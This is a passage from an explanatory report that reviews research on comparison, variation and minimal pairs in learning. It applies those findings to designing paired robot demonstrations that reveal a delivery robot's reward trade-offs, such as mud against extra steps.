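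The results show that well-chosen cases can fail if learners have no reason to compare them. Similarly, someone who receives a robot's weights before seeing a pair of trajectories might check each trajectory against the weights and never compare the two trajectories. Because both groups had the contrasting cases, the results do not show that contrasts are better than other examples.

### What 57 experiments show on average

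The meta-analysis by Alfieri and colleagues combines 57 experiments from 1983 to 2010, so it does not include the later clown study. The experiments took place in classrooms and laboratories, with learners ranging from young children to professionals. Across 336 tests of comparison against an alternative, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.56. An effect of that size would place the average learner who compared ahead of about 69% of learners in the alternative conditions.

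The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if several tests of the same people were independent. When Alfieri and colleagues counted each experiment once, they found an average effect of 0.60 and a wider interval, from 0.47 to 0.72. The size of the effect also depends on what the other learners did.

| What the other learners did | Average advantage of comparing (*d*) | 95% interval |
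|---|---|---|
| Studied the same cases one after another | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| Had traditional instruction, such as a lecture or problems to solve | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| Studied nothing | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Studied material that included an unrelated case | 0.82 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Studied a single case | 0.92 | 0.57 to 1.28 |

The figure of 0.37, from about 200 of the tests, is the most relevant to paired demonstrations because it is the only one for which both groups had the same examples. The figure is larger when the other group studied a single case, partly because a second case adds information. A designer who already plans to show a viewer two trajectories should therefore expect comparing them to add less than the overall average suggests.

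Even 0.37 may be too high if researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results. Alfieri and colleagues calculated that 2,795 unpublished experiments would be needed to make the overall benefit statistically insignificant, but far fewer could make it noticeably smaller. The six experiments from conference proceedings had an average effect of 0.28, compared with 0.59 for those in higher-ranked journals and 0.73 for those in lower-ranked journals.

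About 60% of the variation between experiments reflected differences in the effect rather than sampling error. To explain this variation, Alfieri and colleagues tested 15 characteristics of the studies, and four made a consistent difference.

| Characteristic | Largest effect | Middle | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learners looked for | similarities: 0.68 | both: 0.28 | differences: −0.19 |
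| When they received the principle | after comparing: 1.18 | never: 0.47 | before comparing: 0.37 |
| What they were learning | perceptual: 0.72 | conceptual: 0.54 | procedural: 0.40 |
| When they took the test | immediately: 0.57 | later that day: 0.44 | another day: 0.22 |

These figures come from comparing different experiments, which also varied in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than a single experiment that changes one characteristic. The large effect of receiving the principle afterwards is especially uncertain. It rests on 29 tests, which Alfieri and colleagues attribute to Schwartz and Bransford's three experiments. However, Alfieri and colleagues' list of studies also includes some tests of this kind from two other papers. The effect does agree with Schwartz and Bransford's finding that students needed both the cases and the lecture.

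Perceptual content consists of relations that people see but do not put into words, such as which objects play the same role in two pictures. It had a reliable advantage only over procedures, such as methods for solving equations. Following a robot's route is partly perceptual, but working out the trade-off behind it is more like learning a concept. The drop to 0.22 on later days is more worrying, because an owner may have to predict the robot's behaviour weeks after a demonstration.

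Age, previous experience, and whether the study took place in a classroom or a laboratory made no consistent difference. The result for experience seems to conflict with the equation study in which beginners did better without comparison. But Alfieri and colleagues sorted learners into only three broad levels of experience, while the equation study tested readiness for comparison more directly, by checking whether students knew one of the methods they had to compare.

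The meta-analysis also only partly supports the idea that comparison produces an abstract schema. If comparison did produce one, it should help most when learners have to adapt what they learned to a new kind of problem. In mathematics, the effect was larger on such problems (0.41) than on more similar ones (0.18), but across all subjects it was smaller (0.34, compared with 0.52). Comparison may therefore also help people understand the particular cases they studied.

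### Whether to look for similarities or differences

The finding that people learn more when they look for similarities seems to conflict with the purpose of paired robot demonstrations, which is to make a difference visible, and with variation theory, in which learners notice what varies. Alfieri, Nokes and Schunn offer one explanation, based on structural alignment, in *Aligning the Structural Components Across Learning Tasks of Case Comparisons* (2011), an earlier report on the meta-analysis. They argue that looking for similarities helps learners match the cases, while differences can distract them from what the cases share. Once learners have matched the parts, they can also see the important differences, even if nobody has asked them to.

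This reply is plausible, but the tests may explain much of the result. Most of the 57 experiments taught a single concept or procedure, and most of their tests did not ask learners to tell two concepts apart. Looking for what the examples share prepares learners well for such a test. In the later paper, Alfieri and colleagues accept this limit and recommend having learners look for similarities only when both cases illustrate the same idea.

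The evidence against looking for differences is also thin. All seven tests of looking only for differences came from one experiment, the 2009 equation study in which beginners struggled to compare unfamiliar methods. Their difficulty may have come more from the methods than from looking for differences. Alfieri and colleagues also classed Schwartz and Bransford's experiments, which had some of the largest effects, as searches for similarities. But Schwartz and Bransford had asked students to find the important patterns in the data, and they credited the benefit to the distinctions students noticed. Classing those experiments differently would narrow the gap between looking for similarities and looking for both.

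Alfieri and colleagues suggest discussing similarities before differences. A biology teacher could ask what a cactus and yeast have in common before asking why one is a plant and the other a fungus. The same order would suit a pair of robot trajectories, because the robot's reward function is the same in both. The teacher could first ask what the robot had to choose between in each scene, then what changed between the scenes, and finally what trade-off would explain both choices.

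## Whether varying one thing at a time is what produces the benefit

Viewers can most easily tell what changed between two robot scenes when only one thing did. The experiments on comparison do not show whether people learn more from such pairs, because many experiments used cases that differed in several ways. For instance, the negotiation stories shared a strategy but differed in almost everything else.

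### Three claims about comparison

The case for paired demonstrations draws on three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- *Comparing cases beats studying them separately.* This has the most support, although Alfieri and colleagues found a modest advantage when both groups had the same cases.
- *Similar cases beat dissimilar ones.* This is about how much two cases differ overall.
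- *Varying one aspect at a time beats varying several together.* This is about how many relevant aspects differ, however large each difference is.

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Two scenes with detours of two steps and forty steps look very different, although only one aspect has changed. Two other scenes might look almost identical, although the second has both a detour two steps longer and one more mud patch on the direct route. The delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid losing 3 points in the first scene, and four extra steps to avoid losing 6 in the second. Because it goes round the mud both times, the viewer cannot tell that the longer detour alone would have sent it through.

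Psychologists have evidence on both sides of the second claim. Similar examples are easier to align, but learners may mistake a shared detail for part of the lesson. Guo and Pang (2011), in *Learning a mathematical concept from comparing examples*, give the example of a child who believes that all fruit is round and needs to see a banana. They propose following variation theory's sequence, which varies each critical aspect by itself and then all of them together, instead of asking how similar examples should be overall. This turns the dispute about similarity into the third claim, which they tested.

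### Separate and simultaneous variation in geometry

Guo and Pang's topic was the altitude of a triangle, a line from one corner that meets the opposite side, or its extension, at a right angle. Many students think an altitude must be vertical on the page or must lie inside the triangle. Guo and Pang identified six critical aspects. Three come from the definition: the line passes through a corner, it is perpendicular to a side, and that side is opposite the corner. The other three correct common mistakes: an altitude can point in any direction, it can lie outside the triangle, and each side has its own altitude.

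Fourth-graders in Beijing studied one of three printed packets, assigned at random, for 40 minutes. The *full separation* packet began with three pairs, each containing a correct altitude and an incorrect one that differed in a single aspect. In one pair, the correct line passed through a corner and the incorrect one missed it. Later pages varied direction and then location, and the packet ended with all three altitudes of three different triangles. The *partial separation* packet left out the three incorrect altitudes. The *no separation* packet also left them out and presented the triangles one by one, varying several aspects at once, as ordinary lessons do.

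Guo and Pang then repeated the experiment at a second school, with sixth-graders as well as fourth-graders. The sixth-graders had already learned part of the concept.

| Average score out of 51 | Fourth grade, first school (92 students) | Fourth grade, second school (90 students) | Sixth grade, second school (94 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before studying, all packets | 23.6 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| After full separation | 40.9 | 31.6 | 43.7 |
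| After partial separation | 37.6 | 29.2 | 43.2 |
| After no separation | 35.5 | 24.8 | 42.9 |

After adjustment for earlier scores, full separation beat no separation by 5.3 points in the first experiment (*d* = 0.76) and by 8.1 points among the fourth-graders in the second. Partial separation came in between, but in the first experiment it did not differ significantly from either. The sixth-graders' scores did not differ significantly between packets.

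These are the clearest results in favour of separating aspects, but the packets also differed in other ways. The full separation packet contained more examples and was the only one with incorrect altitudes. Three of the twelve test questions asked students to recognise that a line was not an altitude, and only this group had seen examples of that. Guo and Pang argue that adding examples to the other packets would have created new patterns of variation. In a pilot study, they replaced the incorrect altitudes with correct ones at other angles, but this gave students extra practice with direction. They could instead have given another group three incorrect altitudes that were each wrong in several ways at once. Both groups would then have seen the same number of correct and incorrect examples, and only the number of aspects that differed within a pair would have changed.

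The sixth-graders' result is also hard to interpret. Guo and Pang argue that these students had already noticed some of the aspects and so gained nothing from seeing them separated. However, the sixth-graders began only 3.4 points ahead of the fourth-graders at the first school, who did benefit. They were also two years older, and their scores of about 43 out of 51 left little room for one packet to produce higher scores than another.

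### The same question with equations

A later experiment avoided the problem of unequal examples. Guo, Yang and Ding (2013), in *Effects of example variability and prior knowledge in how students learn*, gave 263 seventh-graders 30 worked examples each, arranged in pairs and spread over three sessions. The type of equation and the method of solving it could each vary within a pair. The methods were multiplying out the brackets and using a shortcut that treats an expression such as (x + 6) as a single unit.

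When only the method varied, students saw one equation solved in both ways. When both the equation and the method varied, they might see 3(x + 8) = 30 solved by multiplying out, next to 2(x + 6) + 3(x + 6) = 40 solved by the shortcut. A student comparing these two solutions has to work out whether the steps differ because of the equation or the method.

Each group followed a different sequence. The scores below are for flexibility in choosing between methods.

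| First session | Second session | Third session | Flexibility out of 24, students who had not used a shortcut before | Flexibility out of 24, students who had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type varies | Method varies | Both vary together | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Method varies | Method varies | Both vary together | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| Type varies | Type varies | Both vary together | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| Type varies | Method varies | One varies at a time | 12.2 | 16.5 |

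The groups in the first and last rows had the same lessons until the third session, when both studied six worked examples. One group's pairs differed in two aspects and the other's in one, so comparing the groups directly tests the third claim. Among students who had not used a shortcut before, those whose pairs differed in one aspect did better on flexibility, and also on solving equations (4.5 against 3.7 out of 7). Both gaps are a little under half a standard deviation. Students who already knew a shortcut did about equally well in both groups.

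Two years later, *Learning from Comparison* (Guo and Yang, 2015) reported the opposite result after assigning 251 seventh-graders to the same four sequences. Students who had not used a shortcut gained the most flexibility and conceptual knowledge from the sequence in the first row, and the sequence in the last row helped them least. For students who had used a shortcut, the first sequence was the worst.

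Chance could easily produce such a reversal. In the earlier experiment, the two groups differed in only three of the fifteen pairs, and each group probably had fewer than 30 students who were new to the shortcut. Together, the two results do not reliably show whether one difference per pair is better than two.

They also weaken the case for variation theory's own sequence, shown in the first row of the table. In 2013 that sequence produced the lowest scores among the students who should have needed it most. Guo and colleagues suggest that one session was too short for students to grasp each aspect, so the mixed pairs overwhelmed them. If so, the groups in the second and third rows, who had each never seen one of the aspects vary separately, should have struggled with the mixed pairs too, but neither group did.

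In *The Number of Varied Critical Aspects in Learning to Solve Equations* (Yang and Guo, 2015), 186 seventh-graders compared examples that varied in type and method, in type only, or in method only. Among students new to the shortcut, those whose examples varied in both gained more flexibility and conceptual knowledge. A lesson therefore should not leave out an aspect that students need, but this result does not settle whether the aspects should change together. The two 2015 papers may describe some of the same students, since removing one group of 65 from 251 leaves exactly 186.

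It also matters which aspect varies. Guo and colleagues describe experiments by Rittle-Johnson and Star in which some students compared two methods for solving the same equation, while others compared two equations solved by the same method. The students who compared methods learned more. A pair that differs in only one way can therefore still be a poor lesson if the learner doesn't need to notice that difference. For example, two scenes that differed only in wall colour would teach the delivery robot nothing about mud.

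### Evidence in favour of variety

Other researchers have found that people learn more from examples that differ widely. In 1994, Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer taught students to solve geometry problems used in programming machine tools. Some students practised on similar problems and others on varied ones. Within each group, some studied worked solutions while others first tried to solve the problems themselves. Among those who studied worked solutions, students given varied problems did better on new problems. This suggests that learning from varied problems takes effort, which students can more easily make when they don't also have to find the solutions.

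A 1996 study by Jill Quilici and Richard Mayer seems to support variety too, but its design also supports separating aspects. College students saw word problems that called for different statistical tests. In one set of examples, each test had its own story topic, so students couldn't tell from the examples alone whether the topic or the test mattered. In the other set, each test appeared with several topics, and the same topics appeared with every test. Students who had studied the second set were more likely to sort new problems by the test they required. They had seen more varied examples of each test, but they could also compare problems on the same topic that needed different tests, which is close to a contrast in variation theory.

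Guo and Pang report that Quilici and Mayer also found that weaker students benefited only from very different examples, while stronger students could learn from any examples. Most accounts of variety predict the reverse, because weaker students should find variety harder to handle. The result is less surprising if the varied set also contained the more useful contrasts, because stronger students could work out the structure without them.

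The timing of the test may also favour one kind of practice. *The Effects of Contextual Interference Learning* (Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on the idea that mixing tasks while learning a skill makes people perform worse during practice but better later. If that also applies to learning concepts, an immediate test would make separate variation look better than it is. Guo and Pang tested their students after a five-minute break, so their results do not show whether the advantage lasts.

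### Interleaving examples from different categories

Teachers also have to decide which examples to put next to each other. In *interleaving*, a learner alternates between categories, for example by looking at a painting by one artist, then one by another, then one by the first again. In *blocking*, the learner sees all of one artist's paintings before moving on to the next artist. Both methods can use the same paintings and differ only in their order.

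*Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) combined 59 studies of this kind, with 238 effect sizes from 158 samples. Interleaving had a moderate average advantage (Hedges' *g* = 0.42, a measure much like Cohen's *d*). The advantage was larger when the categories resembled each other, and when the examples within each category varied more. One explanation is that seeing members of different categories side by side makes their differences easier to notice, while blocking makes it easier to see what members of one category share. Noticing differences would matter most when the categories are easy to confuse.

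This supports putting contrasting cases close together in a lesson, but it is only indirect evidence for the third claim. Two paintings by different artists usually differ in subject, colour and composition as well as style. Interleaving also leaves longer gaps between examples of the same category, and those gaps may help people remember.

The closest equivalent for robots would be to alternate scenes where the robot goes round the mud with scenes where it goes through, instead of showing all the detours first. People who saw Huang and colleagues' simulated car merge only ahead of other vehicles, never behind, apparently concluded that it habitually merged ahead. Alternating the two behaviours would make that mistake less likely, even if the scenes were not closely matched.

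### What an example is contrasted with

The choice of contrast can affect what people learn even when they see the same examples equally often. In *The role of contrast in category learning*, Altenhof and Lupyan (2025) recruited 223 students to learn made-up names for four families of unfamiliar shapes. The shapes formed a circle, each gradually changing into the next. Family A lay between B and D, with C on the opposite side. During training, students saw a name and chose which of two shapes matched it. When the answer was an A, the other shape was always a B for some students and always a D for others.

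Afterwards, students had to name single shapes. When they made a mistake, they chose the neighbouring family that had not been contrasted with the correct one about 53% of the time, and the neighbouring family that had about 38% of the time. For example, if students who had learned A in contrast with B misnamed an A, they were more likely to call it D than B. This happened even though the names and shapes of contrasted families had always appeared together, which might have led students to mix them up.

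When students again had to choose between two shapes, they were more accurate if the shapes came from families they had seen contrasted. This advantage was smaller for unfamiliar shapes near the edges of each family than for the typical shapes used in training. If contrast had worked by sharpening the boundary, the shapes near the edges should have gained the most. Altenhof and Lupyan point out that familiarity could explain this pattern, since students had practised only with typical shapes.

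Altenhof and Lupyan have weaker evidence that contrast also makes families look less alike. When asked which shape was most similar to a target, students chose the contrasted family and the other neighbour about equally often, 46% and 50% of the time. The shapes turned out not to be evenly spaced around the circle, and Altenhof and Lupyan found an effect only after adjusting for the judgements of 91 untrained people.

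The experiment did not vary how many aspects differed, so it does not test the third claim. It does suggest a limit on what viewers can learn from one kind of pair. A viewer who has seen the delivery robot weigh mud only against extra steps may learn that trade-off well but still be unable to predict whether the robot would cross mud to reach a recharge station.

### Clean comparisons that learners design themselves

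Science teachers teach a version of changing one thing at a time called the *control-of-variables strategy*. To find out whether steepness affects how far a ball rolls, a child should compare two ramps that differ in steepness but have the same surface, ball and starting point. In 1999, Zhe Chen and David Klahr taught primary-school children to design such tests. Children who were given both an explanation of the strategy and questions about their experiments learned it and used it with new materials. Those who were given only the questions did not get better at designing tests.

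These lessons teach children to plan a fair test. The children have to choose what to change and understand why changing two things at once would not answer their question. In a paired demonstration, the teacher has already chosen what to change, and the viewer is supposed to learn about the robot. Success in teaching children to design fair tests is therefore not evidence that people learn more from ready-made ones.

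The logic behind the strategy carries over to robot demonstrations. If two scenes differ only in the length of the detour, and a robot with a fixed reward function goes round the mud when the detour is short and through it when the detour is long, then the length of the detour explains the change. This argument for a single difference does not depend on the mixed results with triangles and equations. But a single difference helps only viewers who realise that everything else is the same and understand why that matters, and Chen and Klahr's results suggest that some people need to be told this.

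Viewers can also make the inference from scenes that differ in more than one way. A teacher could show four scenes that combine a short or long detour with one or two mud patches, and a careful viewer could work out the effect of each factor. The practical advantage of a single difference is that the viewer does not have to keep four scenes in mind and choose the right ones to compare.

### Narrow contrasts for noticing, wide variation for applying

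A common way to reconcile these findings is to say that narrow contrasts help people notice an aspect, while wide variation helps them apply it. If so, beginners should learn more from similar examples, and people who already notice the relevant aspect should learn more from varied ones. A lesson that moves from narrow to wide variation should also work better than a lesson that uses only one of the two.

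*Effects of variation and prior knowledge on abstract concept learning*, by Braithwaite and Goldstone, provides the best support for the first two predictions. In its first experiment, participants who knew less learned a mathematical concept better from similar examples, while those who knew more learned it better from varied ones. People who know more may also differ in ability or motivation, so this result alone does not show that knowledge caused the difference. In a second experiment, some participants first received training that drew their attention to the relations behind the concept, and they then learned better from varied examples, as the more knowledgeable participants had. This suggests that a short training session can change which kind of examples helps a learner more.

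The prediction about sequence has less support. Guo and Pang's fourth-graders learned more from narrow contrasts followed by wide variation than from wide variation alone, but no group had only the narrow contrasts. The equation experiments did include such a group. Students new to the shortcut did better without the final mixed session in 2013 but better with it in 2015.

None of these experiments measured noticing and applying separately in the same learners. To test the reconciliation, a researcher would have to check after each lesson whether learners could identify the relevant aspect, and later whether they could use it in a new setting. If the reconciliation is right, narrow contrasts should do more to help learners identify the aspect, and wide variation should do more to help them use it. Until someone runs this test, the reconciliation is a reasonable guess that fits most of the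 results.

Teachers may be able to use narrow comparisons and varied examples together from the start. In Brunmair and Richter's analysis, interleaving worked best when the categories were similar to each other and the examples within them were varied. For a robot, the two scenes in each pair could differ only in the length of the detour, while the map, starting point and patch of mud change from one pair to the next. Viewers would then be less likely to conclude that the robot avoids mud only in one corner.

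### How prior knowledge and the number of aspects matter

Experiments on whether prior knowledge affects how much students gain from varied examples have had mixed results. Guo and colleagues list studies by Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl in which stronger students gained more from varied examples and weaker students from similar ones, much as Braithwaite and Goldstone found. They also list Quilici and Mayer's opposite result, and a study by Renkl and others in which prior knowledge made no difference. One reason may be that researchers define prior knowledge differently. A student's grade, general ability in mathematics and use of a particular shortcut are all imperfect signs of whether the student has noticed the aspect that varies across the examples.

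Most adults can already recognise mud and a longer route. They are probably more like the sixth-graders than the fourth-graders, so separating mud from distance may not help them much to notice either. But they don't know how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid a patch of mud. A controlled pair can still help with that, because it shows which change in the scene altered the robot's choice. Viewers are closer to beginners when a robot responds to something people don't normally consider, such as how far its elbow is from the edge of a table. They may need to see that feature vary by itself before they can notice it.

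Separating aspects should become more useful as their number grows, because more of them could explain any change. The results loosely fit this, since the benefit was clear with six aspects of a triangle and inconsistent with two aspects of an equation. But the topics, students and tests also differed, so the number of aspects may not be the reason. Separation also takes time, because a robot with six features has fifteen pairs to trade off, and showing two scenes for each pair would take thirty scenes. Five well-chosen trade-offs would fix all the ratios between the six weights if each could be measured exactly, but the viewer would have to work out the other ten trade-offs.

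## What counts as a minimal pair when the lesson is a reward trade-off

A teacher who wants to vary one thing at a time has to decide what counts as one thing. Moving a wall one square can change a robot's whole route, while making the mud penalty six times as large may change nothing a viewer can see. Linguists and early artificial intelligence researchers faced similar problems, and their solutions partly apply to robots.

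### From words and arches to robots

In linguistics, a *minimal pair* is two words that differ in one sound and have different meanings, such as "ship" and "sheep". An English speaker can say the "p" in "ship" with or without a puff of air, but those two pronunciations are not a minimal pair because they are the same word. What counts as one sound depends on how the sounds are described. The vowels in "ship" and "sheep" differ in both length and quality, but linguists treat each vowel as a single unit.

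The computer scientist Patrick Winston applied a similar idea to machine learning in *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). He introduced the *near miss*, a non-example that differs from an example of a concept in a single respect. In *Lecture 15* of a 2010 course at MIT, he explained it with an arch made of two upright blocks and a third lying across them. If the uprights no longer support the top block, the structure is not an arch, and the program learns that support is essential. If the uprights touch, the structure is not an arch either, so the program learns that they must stay apart. An arch with a red top instead of a white one is still an arch, so the program learns to accept both colours.

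A learner can draw a false conclusion when two examples differ in two ways at once. *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2010) describes a program that compared an arch with a wedge on top to a non-arch with a rectangular block on top and uprights that touched. The program inferred that every arch needs a wedge, and dropped this rule only after it was given an arch with a rectangular top. In a test on 44 sketches, learning from near misses raised the program's accuracy from 79% to 86%. The program wrongly accepted two sketches instead of eight, but wrongly rejected four instead of one because some of its rules were too strict.

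In robot demonstrations, a change of route can replace the teacher's label "not an arch". An arch either has support or lacks it, but a trade-off is a rate, so one near miss can show that detour length matters without showing exactly how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a mud patch.

### Three kinds of robot pair

A designer can build a pair by changing the robot, the scene or the route on display.

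| Pair | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-robot pair | The scene | The ratio between two weights | With a detour of four extra steps, a robot that loses 3 points per mud patch goes through and one that loses 5 goes round |
| Two-scene pair | The robot | One element of the scene | The same robot goes round when the detour takes two extra steps and through when it takes four |
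| Rejected-route pair | The robot and the scene | The route on display | The robot's two-step detour appears beside the muddy route it rejected |

A two-robot pair can show viewers that robots differ in how far they will go to avoid mud, which helps someone choosing between robots or checking what an update changed. The pair reveals less about either robot alone. A careful viewer who sees the first robot cross the mud can already infer that its penalty for a mud patch is at most that of four steps, and watching the second robot does not narrow that range. Viewers also need to know that the robots have different reward functions, or they might think they are watching one robot behave inconsistently.

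Comparisons between robots often involve more than one difference. Booth and colleagues criticise methods that select interesting moments for each robot separately and play them side by side, because both the scenes and the robots then differ. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, describes a method that compared a safety-based driving program with a speed-based one. The explanation listed five variables and whether the safety-based program preferred smaller or larger values of each. A reader would still have to work out how much speed each program gives up for safety.

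A two-scene pair usually reveals the most about one robot's trade-off because it sets both a lower and an upper limit. In the table's example, the robot's penalty for a mud patch equals the penalty for at least two steps and at most four. The pair also shows what it would take to change the robot's behaviour. But it works only if the viewer knows the reward function is the same in both scenes.

A rejected-route pair shows what the robot could have done instead. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing new from it because they would already have considered every possible route, but people may not think of the relevant one. Even when people see the right alternative, they learn only an upper or a lower limit on the reward trade-off, as they would from a single trajectory.

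Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, generated such pairs for a simulated robot that balances travel time, collisions and intrusion on people in a building. For each concern, their program looks for a route that does better on it than the chosen one. It considers only *Pareto-optimal* routes, which no other route can improve on in one respect without being worse in another. This excludes, for example, a route that is both longer and muddier than the chosen one. Any robot that penalises steps and mud would reject that route, so comparing it with the chosen route shows nothing about the trade-off.

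The program displays both routes, with a message about what the robot would gain and lose by switching. In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 to the expected number of collisions. If the routes are otherwise equal, the robot must treat a collision as at least as bad as 12.5 extra minutes of travel. But the paper's main example is not a minimal pair, because the chosen route is slower but both less intrusive and less likely to cause a collision. A viewer cannot tell which benefit justified the delay, or whether it took both.

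Sukkerd and colleagues also warn that comparing routes with very similar consequences may not help people understand a trade-off, so their method lets the designer ask for alternatives that differ more. They did not test how large the difference should be, but their warning is a reason not to assume that the differences in a minimal pair must be small. A rejected route can be much shorter and much muddier than the chosen one and still differ from it in only two features.

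A designer also shouldn't look for the smallest change in the robot's actions. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard inverse reinforcement learning produces alternatives by changing one action and then continuing as well as possible. In one of their examples, the alternative route avoids the mud at first and then goes through it anyway, which no reward function for the delivery robot would favour. A viewer who has just seen the robot take a short detour is more likely to expect a complete detour in the next scene. If the robot goes through the mud instead, the most useful rejected route to show is the detour the viewer expected.

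### Contrast or generalization

The order in which variation theory presents examples depends on what the teacher wants people to learn. Booth and colleagues apply the theory mostly to a robot's *policy*, the rule that determines its action in every situation. Repetition means watching the robot act several times in the same scene. Contrast means watching different policies in one scene, and generalization means watching one policy in different scenes. In fusion, both the policy and the scene change. Under this mapping, a pair that shows two robots in one scene is a contrast, and a pair that shows one robot in two scenes is a generalization. Contrast comes before generalization, so viewers should see the two-robot pair first.

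The answer changes if the lesson is how detour length affects this robot's choice. The two-scene pair is then a contrast, because only the detour length varies. Booth and colleagues classify demonstrations of one policy in varied situations as contrast when they treat the situation as the aspect in focus, and as generalization when they treat the policy as that aspect. Their workshop paper explicitly separates the thing to be learned from the aspect in focus, so a lesson about a policy can focus on start positions, for example. Both classifications are reasonable, but a designer can use "contrast first" to choose a pair only after naming the lesson and the aspect in focus.

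If the lesson is the trade-off, a two-scene pair is generalization, because the trade-off is the same in both scenes. But while a child can see that a cup is red, a viewer has to infer from routes that a mud patch is worth three steps, and the two-scene pair provides better evidence for that inference. The argument for starting with two robots is therefore strongest for viewers who don't realise that robots can differ in this trade-off.

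Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 papers in which people learned about robots or taught them, mostly influential work from leading conferences. None followed the sequence of repetition, contrast, generalization and fusion. The workshop version of the review covered 40 works and left repetition out of its summary of the sequence, but none of those works followed it either. In one of the reviewed studies, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed people how a robot moved towards different goals under one policy. People got better at predicting its motion, but by less than the researchers had expected. Booth and colleagues suggest that seeing different policies first might have helped.

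They did not test that suggestion. Their review shows that researchers in this sample had not tried the full sequence by 2022, but not whether it would have worked better. The designers of these studies had not consulted variation theory, so they had not considered and rejected the order.

### Why the smallest lesson is a ratio

A pair of demonstrations cannot isolate one weight, even when only that weight differs between the robots. Suppose a second robot loses 5 points per mud patch instead of the delivery robot's 3, and still loses 1 per step. A robot that lost 3 points per mud patch and 0.6 per step would take the same routes as the second robot, because its mud penalty is also 5 times its step penalty. No demonstration can show whether the second robot penalises mud more or steps less.

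Even the number of weights that differ depends on how the designer writes them down. With the recharge station included, the delivery robot's weights for mud, recharging and steps are −3, 3.5 and −1. Lee and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21. If the designer changes the mud weight to −5, the scaled weights become −0.81, 0.57 and −0.16, so all three differ even though only one original weight changed.

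The ratios do not depend on the scale. Changing the mud weight alters how mud trades off against both steps and recharging, but a recharge is still worth 3.5 steps. To teach only the trade-off between mud and steps, the designer can choose a scene with no recharge station.

Viewers can learn the sign of a single weight. If a muddy route and a dry route have the same number of steps and the robot always takes the dry one, mud must carry a penalty, whatever the penalty for a step. To learn how large the penalty is, viewers have to compare it with another penalty or reward. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that demonstrations must cover at least two features at a time. They also tried starting with two features and adding the third later, but this made no significant difference to people's predictions.

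A pair is therefore minimal for a trade-off between two features if it meets three conditions:

1. In each scene, the Pareto-optimal routes differ only in their amounts of those two features.
2. Only one thing changes between the two displays. It can be the ratio of the two weights, the size of one difference between the routes (such as the length of the detour), or which route is on display.
3. The displays show different routes.

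The conditions apply to features, so a designer may move several walls to lengthen a detour. They rule out moving even one wall if that lengthens the detour and also opens a path to a recharge station.

### Hard cases

A tiny difference in weights can change the whole route. Suppose two robots lose 3.9 and 4.1 points per mud patch, and the dry detour takes four extra steps. The first robot crosses the mud and the second takes the detour, so their routes may share little except the start and the goal. This is still a minimal pair, but viewers may mistake a large difference in routes for a large difference in rewards. Each robot gains only 0.1 points by taking its route instead of the other. Both are close to their *tipping point*, the scene in which two behaviours give a robot the same total reward. Printing the number of steps and mud patches beside each route could help viewers see how close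 the choice was.

A large difference in weights can also produce no visible difference in behavior. A robot that loses 5 points per mud patch and one that loses 30 are not a minimal pair if the detour is short enough for both to take it, just as two ways of saying the "p" in "ship" are not a minimal pair in English. If the robots will only ever face single mud patches with detours of less than five steps, viewers do not need to tell them apart.

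Pairs of scenes in which the robot behaves the same way can still be useful, much like Winston's arch with the red top. If the robot takes the same route past white walls and red walls, a viewer has some reason to ignore wall colour. But this conclusion is less certain than it is for the arch, because the colour may have a weight that is too small to change the robot's choice in that scene.

Some features always change together. If mud and shade always occur together, a robot that loses 2 points for mud and 1 for shade behaves exactly like one that loses 3 for mud alone. A viewer who attributes the whole penalty to mud makes the same kind of mistake as McLure and colleagues' program, which could not determine whether the wedge or the gap between the uprights made the difference. The designer can separate the two features by adding a scene with dry shade or sunlit mud. If no such scene is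 possible, viewers can treat shaded mud as a single feature and still predict the robot correctly, but their predictions may fail if the robot later moves somewhere with dry shade.

A skateboard like the one in Lee and colleagues' simulations creates a different problem, because it lowers the penalty for each step. Suppose the delivery robot could ride one and lose only half a point per step. With a detour of four extra steps, it would lose 4 points on foot but 2 on the skateboard. Crossing the mud loses it 3 points, so it would go through the mud on foot and around it when riding. The penalty for a mud patch equals the penalty for three walked steps or six ridden ones, so no single ratio between mud and steps describes the robot's choices.

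The designer can solve this by treating walked and ridden steps as separate features. One pair would show the robot on foot in both scenes, and another would show it riding in both. A pair with one walking scene and one riding scene would make the effect of the skateboard obvious, but it involves three features, so it is not minimal. It could also mislead viewers into thinking that mud is worse for a robot on wheels, because they see only that the ratio has changed. Comparing mud with a recharge station could help rule out that interpretation. If the trade-off between those two is the same on foot and on the skateboard, the simplest explanation is that the penalty for a step has changed.

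Even a pair that meets all three conditions can fail if the viewer has no word for the feature. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot distinguishes between public, semi-private and private areas. To a viewer who doesn't know this distinction, two corridors may look the same, and the robot's preference for one would seem arbitrary. Their method requires the designer to supply a familiar term for each factor the robot weighs. Intrusiveness has no standard unit, so the robot describes a route as, for example, "somewhat intrusive" at two locations instead of giving a total score.

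According to *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015), Winston's method similarly required the teacher to know how the program represented the concept internally. A teacher cannot inspect a person's concepts this way, but can ask the person to describe how two scenes differ before showing the robot's routes. If the person doesn't mention the relevant feature, the teacher can name it or mark it on the map. Lee and colleagues told participants about all the features in advance, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have discovered them from the demonstrations.

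## How much a pair reveals about the reward, worked through with numbers

Once viewers know which features matter, we can calculate how much a pair of demonstrations can teach them about the weight the robot gives each feature. Every choice the robot makes limits what those weights could be, and a good pair sets a lower and an upper limit that are close together. People may not do this calculation well, but doing it for a perfect reasoner shows the most that any viewer could learn.

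### From a choice to a limit on the weights

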